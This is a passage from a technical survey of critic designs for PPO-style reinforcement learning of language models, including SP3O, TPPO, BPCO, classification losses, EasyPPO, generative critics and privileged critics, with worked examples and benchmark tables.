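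Wang and colleagues show that predicting the true value of each prefix still minimises expected squared error, so flat predictions are not optimal overall. Suppose every response passes through prefix A. A quarter then continue to prefix B, from which 80% succeed, and the rest continue to prefix C, from which none succeed. The true values are 0.2 at A, 0.8 at B and 0 at C.

| Responses | Share | Loss with true values | Loss with 0.5 at A and B, 0 at C |
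|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 25% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Through C | 75% | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| All | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Raising the prediction at A to 0.5 helps on responses that pass through B but does more harm on those that pass through C. So with enough data, the critic would learn the true values despite the variance penalty.

The penalty can flatten predictions only when data or network capacity is limited or optimisation is imperfect. Limited data is a plausible cause because a long prefix rarely occurs more than once in training. If the only response through A continued to B, the data would contain no evidence against the flat predictions. A critic that memorises individual responses would also become flat, because predicting a response's final reward at every position minimises the loss on that response. The FrozenLake result is consistent with limited data as the cause, since a fixed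 amount of training covers each cell of a larger grid less thoroughly. It does not rule out the other two causes, because a larger grid is also harder to represent and to optimise.

Li and colleagues also found evidence of an optimization problem. Neighboring prefixes differ by one token, and the critic's hidden states for them are very similar. A linear value head's gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the hidden state. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the errors in a successful response all have the same sign, so similar hidden states give gradients that point in nearly the same direction. To widen the gap between two predictions, an update has to move one more than the other, which is difficult when their gradients are almost the same.

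Their measurements support this account. Gradients at different positions within a response stayed closely aligned throughout training, though less so for positions farther apart. A 5,000-token response therefore gives the critic much less independent information than 5,000 separate examples would. The measurements do not show how much of the flattening comes from this redundancy and how much from the variance penalty.

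### SP3O: training the critic at a few positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP3O (sparse proximal policy optimization), applies the critic's loss only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. For responses of at least 6,144 tokens, it also applies the loss at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update is the same as in PPO.

The new critic tracked changes better. Li and colleagues subtracted each response's average from both the predictions and the Monte Carlo values, and found that the squared error was 36% lower 30% of the way through the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP3O trains the critic at these positions, so the improvement may be different elsewhere. The new critic was also better at separating successful responses from failed ones.

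The trained policies improved too. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six reasoning benchmarks outside the training domain.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

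The gain over PPO in mathematics was 8.0 points on the smaller model but only 2.0 on the larger one.

The ablations do not fully support the proposed explanation. Three fixed positions worked well, but three random positions gave an accuracy of 36.59, slightly below ordinary PPO, so using fewer positions is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to spacing, because random positions can fall close together. But if the positions are drawn uniformly, the closest two are on average an eighth of the response apart, or about 625 tokens in a 5,000-token response. The gradients would therefore rarely come from near-identical prefixes.

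The variance penalty does not easily explain the difference either. It applies to the three chosen positions whether they are fixed or random. Performance was similar with three, four and eight positions but fell towards the PPO level with 16, although the penalty is not much stronger with 16 than with eight.

Adding the position 95% of the way through the response raised accuracy from 44.10 to 45.57 and cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.33% to 1.12%. Some of SP3O's benefit may therefore come from preventing degenerate endings rather than from better credit for reasoning steps.

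### TPPO: adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic produces its predictions instead of where it is trained. Their method, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), starts from Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, let $V_t$ be the chance of success from prefix $s_t$. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the next token is $y_t$ among continuations that eventually succeed, and $p_0$ the same probability among those that fail. After the policy writes $y_t$, the chance of success becomes

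$$V_{t+1} = \frac{V_t\,p_1}{V_t\,p_1 + (1-V_t)\,p_0}$$

Dividing this by the corresponding chance of failure gives the odds of success:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Each token multiplies the odds by $p_1/p_0$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{logit}\,V_{t+1} = \text{logit}\,V_t + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$$

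For example, suppose the value is 0.5 and the next token occurs in 30% of successful continuations but only 10% of failed ones. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3, so the value becomes 0.75. If the following token occurs in 5% of successful continuations and 45% of failed ones, the odds fall to 1/3 and the value falls to 0.25. In log-odds, the two changes are +1.10 and −2.20.

Before TPPO, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) used the same relationship in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. They applied Bayes' rule to assign credit by comparing an action's probability given the outcome with its probability under the policy.

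TPPO's critic produces one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right)$$

The critic learns from the final reward alone, with a cross-entropy loss in place of squared error. Because the number at position $i$ affects every later prediction, its gradient combines all their errors:

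$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\left(\hat V_t - R\right)$$

If a successful four-token response has predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the gradients for its four numbers are −0.45, −0.325, −0.225 and −0.05. The numbers therefore get different training signals even though every position has the same target.

The derivation does not guarantee that the critic learns the true ratios. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a running sum of log-odds changes, so an ordinary critic with a sigmoid output could represent the same predictions. TPPO changes how easily the network learns them. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a learned log-ratio needs testing. It scored tokens by comparing a model's probabilities after a helpful explanation with those after an incorrect one. On AIME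 problems, this score separated correct from incorrect responses no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505.

TPPO's outputs also depart from the Bayesian interpretation. The first number should reflect the prompt's difficulty, but it averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of only 0.005. The critic began almost every response with a prediction of about 0.49, so later numbers had to reflect both difficulty and the effects of individual tokens. Using a separate output layer for the first number made initial predictions vary more but training less stable.

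### TPPO's results

TPPO scored 7.0 points higher than PPO on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher on Qwen3-8B-Base. The mathematics rows in the table average seven benchmarks. The coding row averages five, and its rewards come from running the code.

| Model and task | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
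| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 1 | 37.4 | not applicable | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 1 | 54.0 | not applicable | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, scientific coding | 8 | 65.2 | not reported | 72.2 |

The improvement in tracking was much smaller. To compare critics on equal terms, Wang and colleagues froze one policy and trained three critics on it.

| Critic | Sign accuracy, all non-zero changes | Sign accuracy, changes above one standard error |
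|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

TPPO's critic scored 52.7%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 53.8%, so it did slightly better than chance. Its lead over the standard critic was larger during policy training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, partly because the standard critic got worse.

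Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages matched the sign of the Monte Carlo advantages 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment. At λ = 1, any critic with predictions strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to every token in a successful response and a negative one to every token in a failed response. The Monte Carlo advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations had the same outcome as the response, in which case it is zero and counts as a mismatch. The agreement rate therefore mainly reflects how often the outcome was still uncertain. At those four checkpoints, the share of intervals in which the Monte Carlo value changed was 14 to 20 percentage points higher under TPPO's policy than under PPO's, which nearly matches the reported gain.

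### How small tracking gains could accompany large policy gains

The main SP3O and TPPO experiments used λ = 1, which made the critic only a baseline, so better predictions could help mainly by reducing noise. Li and colleagues show that the critic's errors within a response cancel on average but still add noise to a finite batch.

Lower noise can matter a lot when batches are small. Wei and colleagues approximate the agreement between a batch gradient and the true gradient as $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $c$ is the agreement with unlimited data, $\nu$ measures noise and $B$ is the batch size, so halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the batch. In control tasks, Ilyas and colleagues found that a value network improved the gradient estimates only slightly, but agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

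Sign accuracy may also understate an improvement because it counts large and small changes equally. Suppose 5 of 100 intervals have changes of 0.5 and the other 95 have changes of 0.02. A critic that gets the sign right on the five large changes and guesses on the rest scores 52.5%, although those five intervals contain 57% of the total change. If TPPO worked this way, its accuracy should have risen clearly once the smallest changes were excluded, but it rose only from 52.7% to 53.9%.

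The policy gains may also come from better predictions of the overall level of success. On AIME responses, TPPO's average error against Monte Carlo values was lower than PPO's at every position tested. TPPO's sigmoid output keeps predictions between 0 and 1. A standard critic can predict 1.1 for a prefix of a successful response, which gives the next token a negative advantage at λ = 1.

The change of loss explains part of the gain. A standard critic with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss improved on ordinary PPO but did not match TPPO. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training, so the running sum helps only with a suitable loss. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that changing only the critic's output layer and loss raised average mathematics accuracy from 15.88% to 18.74% and made predictions better calibrated. Its simplest version, which predicted success or failure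 with a binary loss, scored 15.50%, below the baseline. Changing the output and loss can therefore help without a mechanism for tracking steps, but a binary loss does not always help. The next section covers *Bringing Value Models Back*, which uses critics that generate text before predicting.

PPO scored below GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base in both the SP3O and TPPO papers, so part of each gain may come from fixing a weak PPO run. Some of TPPO's gain may also come from keeping the policy's outputs varied for longer, which can improve exploration. The two papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence. Neither tested rewards learned from human preferences.

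The most direct evidence linking tracking to policy improvement comes from a run in which Wang and colleagues set the policy's λ to 0 and divided each response into segments. All tokens in a segment received the predicted change in value across it, so the policy learned almost entirely from the changes that sign accuracy measures. TPPO outperformed PPO in this run, which suggests that its predicted changes contain useful information. It also outperformed PPO at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and the lead at λ = 1 means that tracking is probably not the only source of the gain.

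## Output heads, losses and critics that reason before predicting

Besides TPPO's running sum, researchers have changed the critic's output layer, its loss and the amount of computation it does before predicting. The usual linear layer trained with squared error can predict values outside the reward range. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the prediction rises from 0.9 to 1.3 after a token, the TD error is 0.4, although a true value of 0.9 could rise by at most 0.1.

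### Bounded predictions and raw advantages in BPCO

Qi and colleagues developed BPCO by changing one part of a standard recipe at a time. They tested each change on the 1,460 mathematics problems from their critic warm-up test, all of which the model could already solve. A sound recipe should bring the training reward close to 100% on such a small set, so failure to do so suggests an optimisation problem.

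PPO failed this test even at λ = 1, where the reward rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues therefore changed the policy's loss first. PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 0.2 on the ratio's distance from 1, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to only 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. A variant called DPPO limits the absolute change in probability instead. It was stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99, so they kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test for the critic.

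Next they limited the critic's predictions to the reward range. If $z_\phi(s_t)$ is the output of the linear layer, the predicted value is

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \frac{R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{2} + \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\pi}\,\arctan z_\phi(s_t)$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.97. This mapping removed the extreme predictions and let the training reward approach 1. Training became even steadier when the critic learned from observed rewards, as described earlier.

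With squared error, the arctangent also makes the critic slow to correct wrong predictions near 0 or 1. The gradient reaching the linear layer is proportional to the arctangent's slope, which is about a hundred times smaller when the layer outputs 10 (a prediction of 0.97) than when it outputs 0. A sigmoid output with cross-entropy loss avoids this because the sigmoid's slope cancels, leaving a gradient of $V_\phi - R$. Qi and colleagues compared the arctangent only with a linear head.

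They then stopped normalising the advantages in each batch. As a policy approaches its best possible performance, its advantages and updates should shrink, but dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents this. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. At λ = 1, a success has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure −0.99, and the standard deviation is about 0.1. Normalisation therefore multiplies both advantages, and any noise in the critic's predictions, by about ten. At a success rate of 99.9%, the factor is about 32.

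Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same, the advantages stayed small and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher. The updates may still shrink less than the advantages, because optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients by their recent size.

### BPCO on larger models and other rewards

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with two baselines, using DPPO for all three. The critic baseline also used observed-reward targets and length-adaptive GAE, so it differed from BPCO only in its linear head and normalised advantages. The group baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. It sampled 16 responses per prompt to BPCO's one, but used fewer prompts, so every method trained on the same number of responses per iteration.

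| Model | Training task | BPCO and the critic baseline | BPCO and Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 mathematics problems | BPCO better | BPCO better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DAPO-Math-17K | BPCO much better | BPCO better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | BPCO much better | Similar |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts scored with rubrics | BPCO faster, slightly higher final reward | BPCO faster, similar final reward |

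The mathematics rewards came from checking answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the critic baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps. In the rubric task, another language model scored each response against a list of criteria specific to the prompt. The result extends BPCO beyond checked answers, but not to reward models trained on human preferences.

An ablation on the 40,300 problems suggests that the bounded head mattered more than removing normalisation. Removing the bound slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while restoring normalisation had only a modest effect. Qi and colleagues attribute that modest effect to the policy still being some way from its best performance.

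Matching the number of responses favors BPCO over Dr. GRPO because it ignores the memory and computation the critic needs and gives BPCO 16 times as many different prompts in each iteration. The extra prompts may explain part of BPCO's lead over Dr. GRPO, but they cannot explain its lead over the critic baseline, which also used one response per prompt.

### Value learning as classification

A critic can also predict a probability distribution over possible values. The designer divides the value range into $m$ bins with centers $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and the critic gives each bin a probability $p_i$. The value used for the advantages is the mean of this distribution. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the critic's distribution and a target distribution $q$:

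$$V_\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(s)\, z_i, \qquad L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log p_i(s)$$

*Start Classifying* applies this idea to PPO with HL-Gauss targets, which use a normal curve to spread each observed return over nearby bins. When the reward is 0 or 1, the critic has 101 bins covering values from −0.1 to 1.1, and the curve's standard deviation is 0.009, or three quarters of a bin's width. A return of 1 puts about 49% of the target probability in the bin containing 1, and 26% and 20% in the two bins beside it. The range extends past 0 and 1 so that the curve isn't cut in half at either end. The larger output layer adds almost nothing to training time.

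The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with λ = 1 and changed only the critic's output and loss. The table gives average accuracy on five competition benchmarks and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Critic | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, target in one bin | 14.86 | 43.55 |
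| 101 bins, target split between two bins | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss target | 18.74 | 48.06 |
| No critic (DAPO) | 16.00 | 42.34 |

It is unclear why the four classification losses differ so much. At λ = 1, every return is 0 or 1, so the middle bins never receive target probability. All four losses therefore train the critic to estimate the same thing, the chance of success, and differ mainly in how they spread each target over neighboring bins. *Start Classifying* suggests that smoother targets make optimization easier by discouraging extreme predictions. With more smoothing, however, average accuracy fell to 17.00 at a standard deviation of one bin and to 16.48 at two. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

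HL-Gauss also improved on squared error in three other settings with automatically checked answers. Average accuracy rose from 15.33% to 17.18% on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 37.45% to 39.15% on mathematics with tools, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on question answering with search. Because accuracy rose each time, chance is less likely to explain the whole gain.

Better calibration is a plausible cause. The squared-error critic tended to overestimate prefixes that were likely to fail. If a prefix has a 10% chance of success and the critic predicts 50%, a rare success gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.9. For AIME prefixes with less than a 50% chance of success, HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, from 0.296 to 0.121.

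*Start Classifying* also points to the balance between positive and negative advantages. On AIME 2024, the squared-error critic gave successes an average advantage of 0.227 and failures −0.597, compared with 0.458 and −0.466 for HL-Gauss. If a critic's predictions are right on average, its advantages average to zero over all responses, so the averages for successes and failures should be equal in size only when half the responses succeed. Equal sizes are therefore not a goal in themselves, and the squared-error critic's averages would be consistent with a success rate of 72%.

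Changing the loss may correct the general level of a critic's predictions without making it better at following individual steps. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-policy test, for example, switching to cross-entropy barely changed the standard critic's sign accuracy.

Other critics predict the whole distribution of returns. *DVPO* (2025) averages the outputs of several heads that each predict a set of quantiles. A quantile is the return that a given share of outcomes fall below. *DFPO* (2026) extends GAE to quantiles by subtracting matching quantiles of successive predictions. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the prediction changes from (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the mean difference is 0.2, the same as the change in value. For a pass-or-fail reward, quantiles add no information because the mean already determines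 the whole distribution. They could add some when rewards take many values, as reward-model scores do.

### Repairing the squared-error loss

Changing the loss can also make a linear head with squared error work better. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) identified two problems with how critics are usually trained.

The first concerns responses that reach the length limit before finishing. Some systems exclude them from training because their rewards are unreliable. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are cut off and earn 0, while 60% of the others are correct. The expected reward is 0.3, but a critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.6. Finished responses then have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce finishing. With a prediction of 0.3, their average advantage is 0.3. In a coding experiment, excluding cut-off responses from both the policy's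 and the critic's updates raised the reward of finished responses, but eventually almost every response was cut off. EasyPPO excludes them only from the policy's updates.

The second problem is that rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. For a linear head with hidden state $h$, the expected squared size of the gradient is

$$\|h\|^2\left[\left(V_\phi(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\right]$$

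As predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second remains. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points on one prompt and 3 on another, the first prompt's typical gradient becomes ten times as large, even when both predictions are correct. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, with a lower limit on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This balances the prompts without changing the best prediction for any prefix. Estimating the standard deviation requires several responses per prompt, and the experiments used 16 or 32.

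EasyPPO also uses smaller critic batches, so that fewer responses are affected when an outlier causes gradient clipping to shrink an update. Its best validation scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 14.89% on coding with graded scores, 2.28% on AIME 2024 and 9.47% on question answering with search. Only EasyPPO stayed stable on all three tasks. HL-Gauss PPO did not, which suggests that classification alone does not prevent instability. Zhou and colleagues show one run per method and task, so the evidence on stability is limited.

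### Critics that answer in text

A critic can also keep the language model's original output layer and state the value as text. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses one network as both policy and critic. When prompted for a value, the network outputs a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1, which it learns to do through next-token prediction. The most probable output is always taken as the value, so training on single pass-or-fail outcomes would favor values of 0 or 1. The training target is therefore the average outcome over a group of continuations, rounded to the nearest tenth.

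AC2 exceeded GRPO's best score on olympiad proofs while using 2.5 times less compute to generate text. AC2 also changes how much text each value covers and when the policy may rely on the critic, so the result is weak evidence about the answer format.

GenAC, introduced in *Bringing Value Models Back*, has the critic write a short analysis before it gives a score. The critic receives the problem and the partial solution, with instructions to consider the problem's difficulty, the policy's ability and any progress or errors so far. It then gives an integer from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the value. GenAC does this for each segment of about 120 tokens, and every token in a segment shares the value.

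The prompt also includes the current policy's size and a running average of its rewards, for example "8B" and 0.29. This is called in-context conditioning, and it gives the critic some information about the policy's improvement before the critic's own weights have adapted.

Training has three stages:

1. GPT-5 writes analyses of partial solutions to 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate them.
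2. The policy is frozen while the critic learns by reinforcement learning. A score of $\hat v$ earns the critic a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $R$ is the observed outcome, and an unreadable answer earns 0.
3. The policy and critic train together, with the critic's rewards unchanged.

The critic's average reward is highest when its score equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, a score of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.76, a score of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a score of 1 gives 0.60. The difference in reward between neighboring scores is therefore small and easily obscured by the noise of single outcomes.

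The table shows the mean squared error against Monte Carlo values, with and without the description of the policy.

| Critic | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5's error was more than twice that of the fully trained critic, probably because GPT-5 had not learned what this policy could do. The imitation stage mainly kept the analyses at a steady length. Skipping it raised the final error only from 0.051 to 0.056.

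The description reduced the error in every row, but the policy was fixed throughout the test, so the results do not show that the description reduces critic lag. A single average also does not show which kinds of problems or methods the policy has improved on.

### The scaling experiment

The GenAC paper also tests whether a larger scalar critic predicts values more accurately. It trains critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, with ten random seeds for each size. It tunes the learning rate and number of training steps for each scalar critic, then measures the critic's error on 14,190 prefixes, using 16 continuations per prefix as the reference.

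The scalar critics' errors were similar at every model size and varied widely between seeds. The generative critics had lower errors than the scalar critics at every size, and their errors fell consistently with model size and varied less between seeds.

The generative critic's lead was larger on problems unlike its training data. Its error was 20% lower on problems from the training distribution, 39% lower on MATH500 and 52% lower on AIME 2024. It was also better at choosing among possible next segments, picking the best of two 71% of the time and the best of eight 33% of the time, compared with 60% and 20% for a scalar critic. Random choice would give 50% and 12.5%.

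### GenAC's policy results and cost

The gains in policy training were much smaller. After 200 steps on mathematics with checked answers, GenAC's single run averaged 51.90% across six benchmarks. VC-PPO's three runs averaged 50.85%, and the best reached 51.23%. GenAC led VC-PPO's average by 3.8 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AMC 2023, but the two were within half a point on the other four.

λ was 1, as in the main SP3O and TPPO experiments, so more accurate values could help mainly by reducing noise. This may be why a large improvement in the critic produced a small improvement in the policy. GenAC's lead was still growing in the second half of training, so a longer run might show a larger difference.

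The analyses require a lot of computation. The critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of the response, so it processes 3.5 tokens for each response token, including the response itself. The developers estimate that an iteration takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. This estimate counts the text of each response only once, which is accurate only if the critic can reuse its work on earlier parts of the response. Using longer segments, or training the critic on only some of its analyses, would reduce the computation.

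### Can a scalar critic represent the value function?

*Bringing Value Models Back* offers a theoretical explanation for the scaling result. A scalar critic has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential computing steps before it predicts. Some value functions may need more steps, and a critic that writes an analysis gets extra steps with each token it writes.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems based on logic circuits. At each step, the agent chooses a gate to evaluate, and it earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A good policy is simple, because it only has to choose a gate whose inputs are known. The value of the starting state is the circuit's final output, and computing it may require evaluating many gates one after another. This computation is P-complete,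 meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

The other result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which shows that circuits of a fixed depth can simulate transformers with limited numerical precision. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as researchers widely believe, no such transformer of fixed depth can compute the circuit values exactly for inputs of every size. Adding parameters without adding sequential steps would not remove this limit.

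The theorem shows that hard value functions exist, but not that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are hard to predict. It also concerns exact computation, while a critic only needs good approximations on the prefixes it encounters. In four simulated robot tasks, Feng and Zhong found that small networks had larger errors when approximating optimal values than optimal policies. This suggests that values can be harder to approximate than policies outside the constructed cases, but it does not show this for language models.

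The theorem is also about the optimal value function, while a critic predicts the value of the current policy. The two are equal only if the policy is optimal. In language tasks, the prefix also contains the policy's earlier reasoning, so the critic may have much less left to compute once that reasoning is mostly complete.

The scaling experiment is also inconclusive. Errors that stay flat as the model grows are consistent with the theory, but also with a shortage of training data, since each response gives the critic only one noisy outcome. Some seeds did much better than others, and a limit on what critics can represent cannot explain this, because critics of the same size and design can represent the same functions. The variation suggests an optimisation problem.

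GenAC's lower error may not come from its extra reasoning steps, because GenAC also keeps the pretrained output layer, learns from a different loss and receives a description of the policy. The description alone does not explain the lead, since GenAC's error without it was 0.058, still below the scalar critic's 0.067. A more direct test would be to train a generative critic to give its score without first writing an analysis.

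BPCO, HL-Gauss, EasyPPO and TPPO all bring gains while predicting values in a single pass. These methods therefore fix some failures of scalar critics without extra reasoning steps, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty lies in how researchers train the critics. Extra reasoning may still help on prefixes where judging the solution takes many steps, but the existing experiments do not show how common those prefixes are.

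## Giving the critic information hidden from the policy

Giving a critic more information can also improve its predictions. Developers discard the critic when training ends, so its input can include things the policy won't have in use, such as a reference answer, a grading rubric, hidden software tests or a solved puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues call a critic with such input a privileged value function. *ReDiPPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds just one sentence to the critic's prompt, "The ground truth answer is" followed by the answer, while the policy still receives only the problem.

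A critic that is given the answer to a problem can check whether the intermediate results in a partial solution are consistent with it. Without the answer, the critic may have to solve the problem itself before it can estimate whether the partial solution is likely to reach the correct answer.

The idea comes from robotics and games. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained robot policies that acted on camera images, while the critic received the simulator's full state. Qi and colleagues point to StarCraft systems whose critics received game information hidden from the players. The closest language-model forerunner that Venkatraman and colleagues identify is SWEET-RL (2025). It used hidden information to score an agent's turns, then trained the policy on pairs of better and worse turns.

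### When the gradient stays unbiased

Let $z$ be the extra information. The prediction $V_\phi(s_t, z)$ is a valid baseline if, given the prefix $s_t$, $z$ is independent of the next token $y_t$. The expectation then splits into two factors, and the second is zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_\phi(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V_\phi(s_t,z) \mid s_t\right] \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = 0$$

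A fixed reference answer meets this condition because it does not depend on what the policy writes, but the response's own reward does not meet it. In the two-token example from the first section, the first token earns 1, the second earns 0 and the true gradient is 0.25.

| Critic's extra input | Prediction if token 1 follows | Prediction if token 2 follows | Gradient estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
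| Fixed answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The response's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The first critic is inaccurate, since the true value is 0.5, but the mean gradient is still correct. The second critic predicts every reward perfectly, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Its explained variance would be 1, so this kind of leak can make a critic look excellent. The critic's input must also exclude later tokens of the same response, and any tool output or verifier feedback that follows them, because these can depend on the current token.

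A reward can also leak through the critic's weights. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic on each batch before computing that batch's advantages, which breaks the condition (see the section on critic lag). Omitting this step lowered average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.28% to 55.00%, so the benefit of a more current critic may have outweighed the bias. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid the problem by storing the critic's predictions before training it on the responses.

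The condition covers only the critic's use as a baseline, so an inaccurate critic can still cause bias when λ is below 1. Most of the experiments below use λ = 1, where the hidden information can help the policy only by reducing noise.

A critic that receives hidden information also needs the prefix. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), early robotics critics that received only the hidden state gave biased gradients, and Baisero and Amato corrected the bias in 2022 by adding the agent's history. Critics for language models normally meet this requirement because they read the whole prefix.

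### What the variance inequality guarantees

For an ideal predictor, extra information can never increase the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, z])^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t])^2\right]$$

The difference between the two sides is the average squared change that $z$ makes to the ideal prediction. Suppose a coding task uses one of two hidden test suites, chosen with equal probability, and a partial program will pass the lenient one 90% of the time and the strict one 10% of the time. If its input doesn't identify the suite, an ideal critic predicts 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If its input does identify the suite, it predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and the error falls to 0.09.

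A reference answer is different because the prompt already determines it. An ideal critic could work out the answer itself, so the two sides are equal. They are also equal when $z$ consists of other responses to the same prompt, provided the policy is fixed and samples each response independently, because the other responses then do not change the current response's chance of success.

The inequality therefore doesn't explain most of the gains reported for language models. Qi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues note that an answer adds no information in principle but can make the value easier for a finite network to approximate. The critic of Liang and colleagues reads other responses, which help an imperfect critic estimate how hard the problem is and how well the current policy handles it. This describes their gains better than their own explanation, which attributes them to missing information.

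The guarantee also doesn't cover what a network learns in practice. Liang and colleagues prove a version of it for the best critic in a limited class, provided that critics in the class can ignore the extra text, but training may not find that critic. Wu and colleagues found that a critic with access to a worked solution predicted less accurately than an ordinary critic early in a response and more accurately near the end. It was also less well calibrated.

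### Mistral AI's Le Critique experiments

Venkatraman and colleagues compared a group baseline, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

 

Both critics used λ = 1 and had only 20 warm-up updates before policy training. All rewards came from automatic checks.

- Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated reasoning puzzles. The privileged critic received the correct answer.
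- CodeIO asks the policy to predict a program's output from its input, or a possible input from its output. The privileged critic received the other three responses in the group and their rewards, but no reference answer.
- In Sudoku, the policy filled in one cell per turn, over as many as 32,768 tokens. The privileged critic received the solved grid.

| Task | Responses per prompt | Ordinary critic compared with the group baseline | Best method |
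|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | not applicable | Privileged critic |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Better | Privileged critic |
| CodeIO | 4 | Slightly worse | Privileged critic |
| Sudoku | 4 | Worse | Privileged critic |

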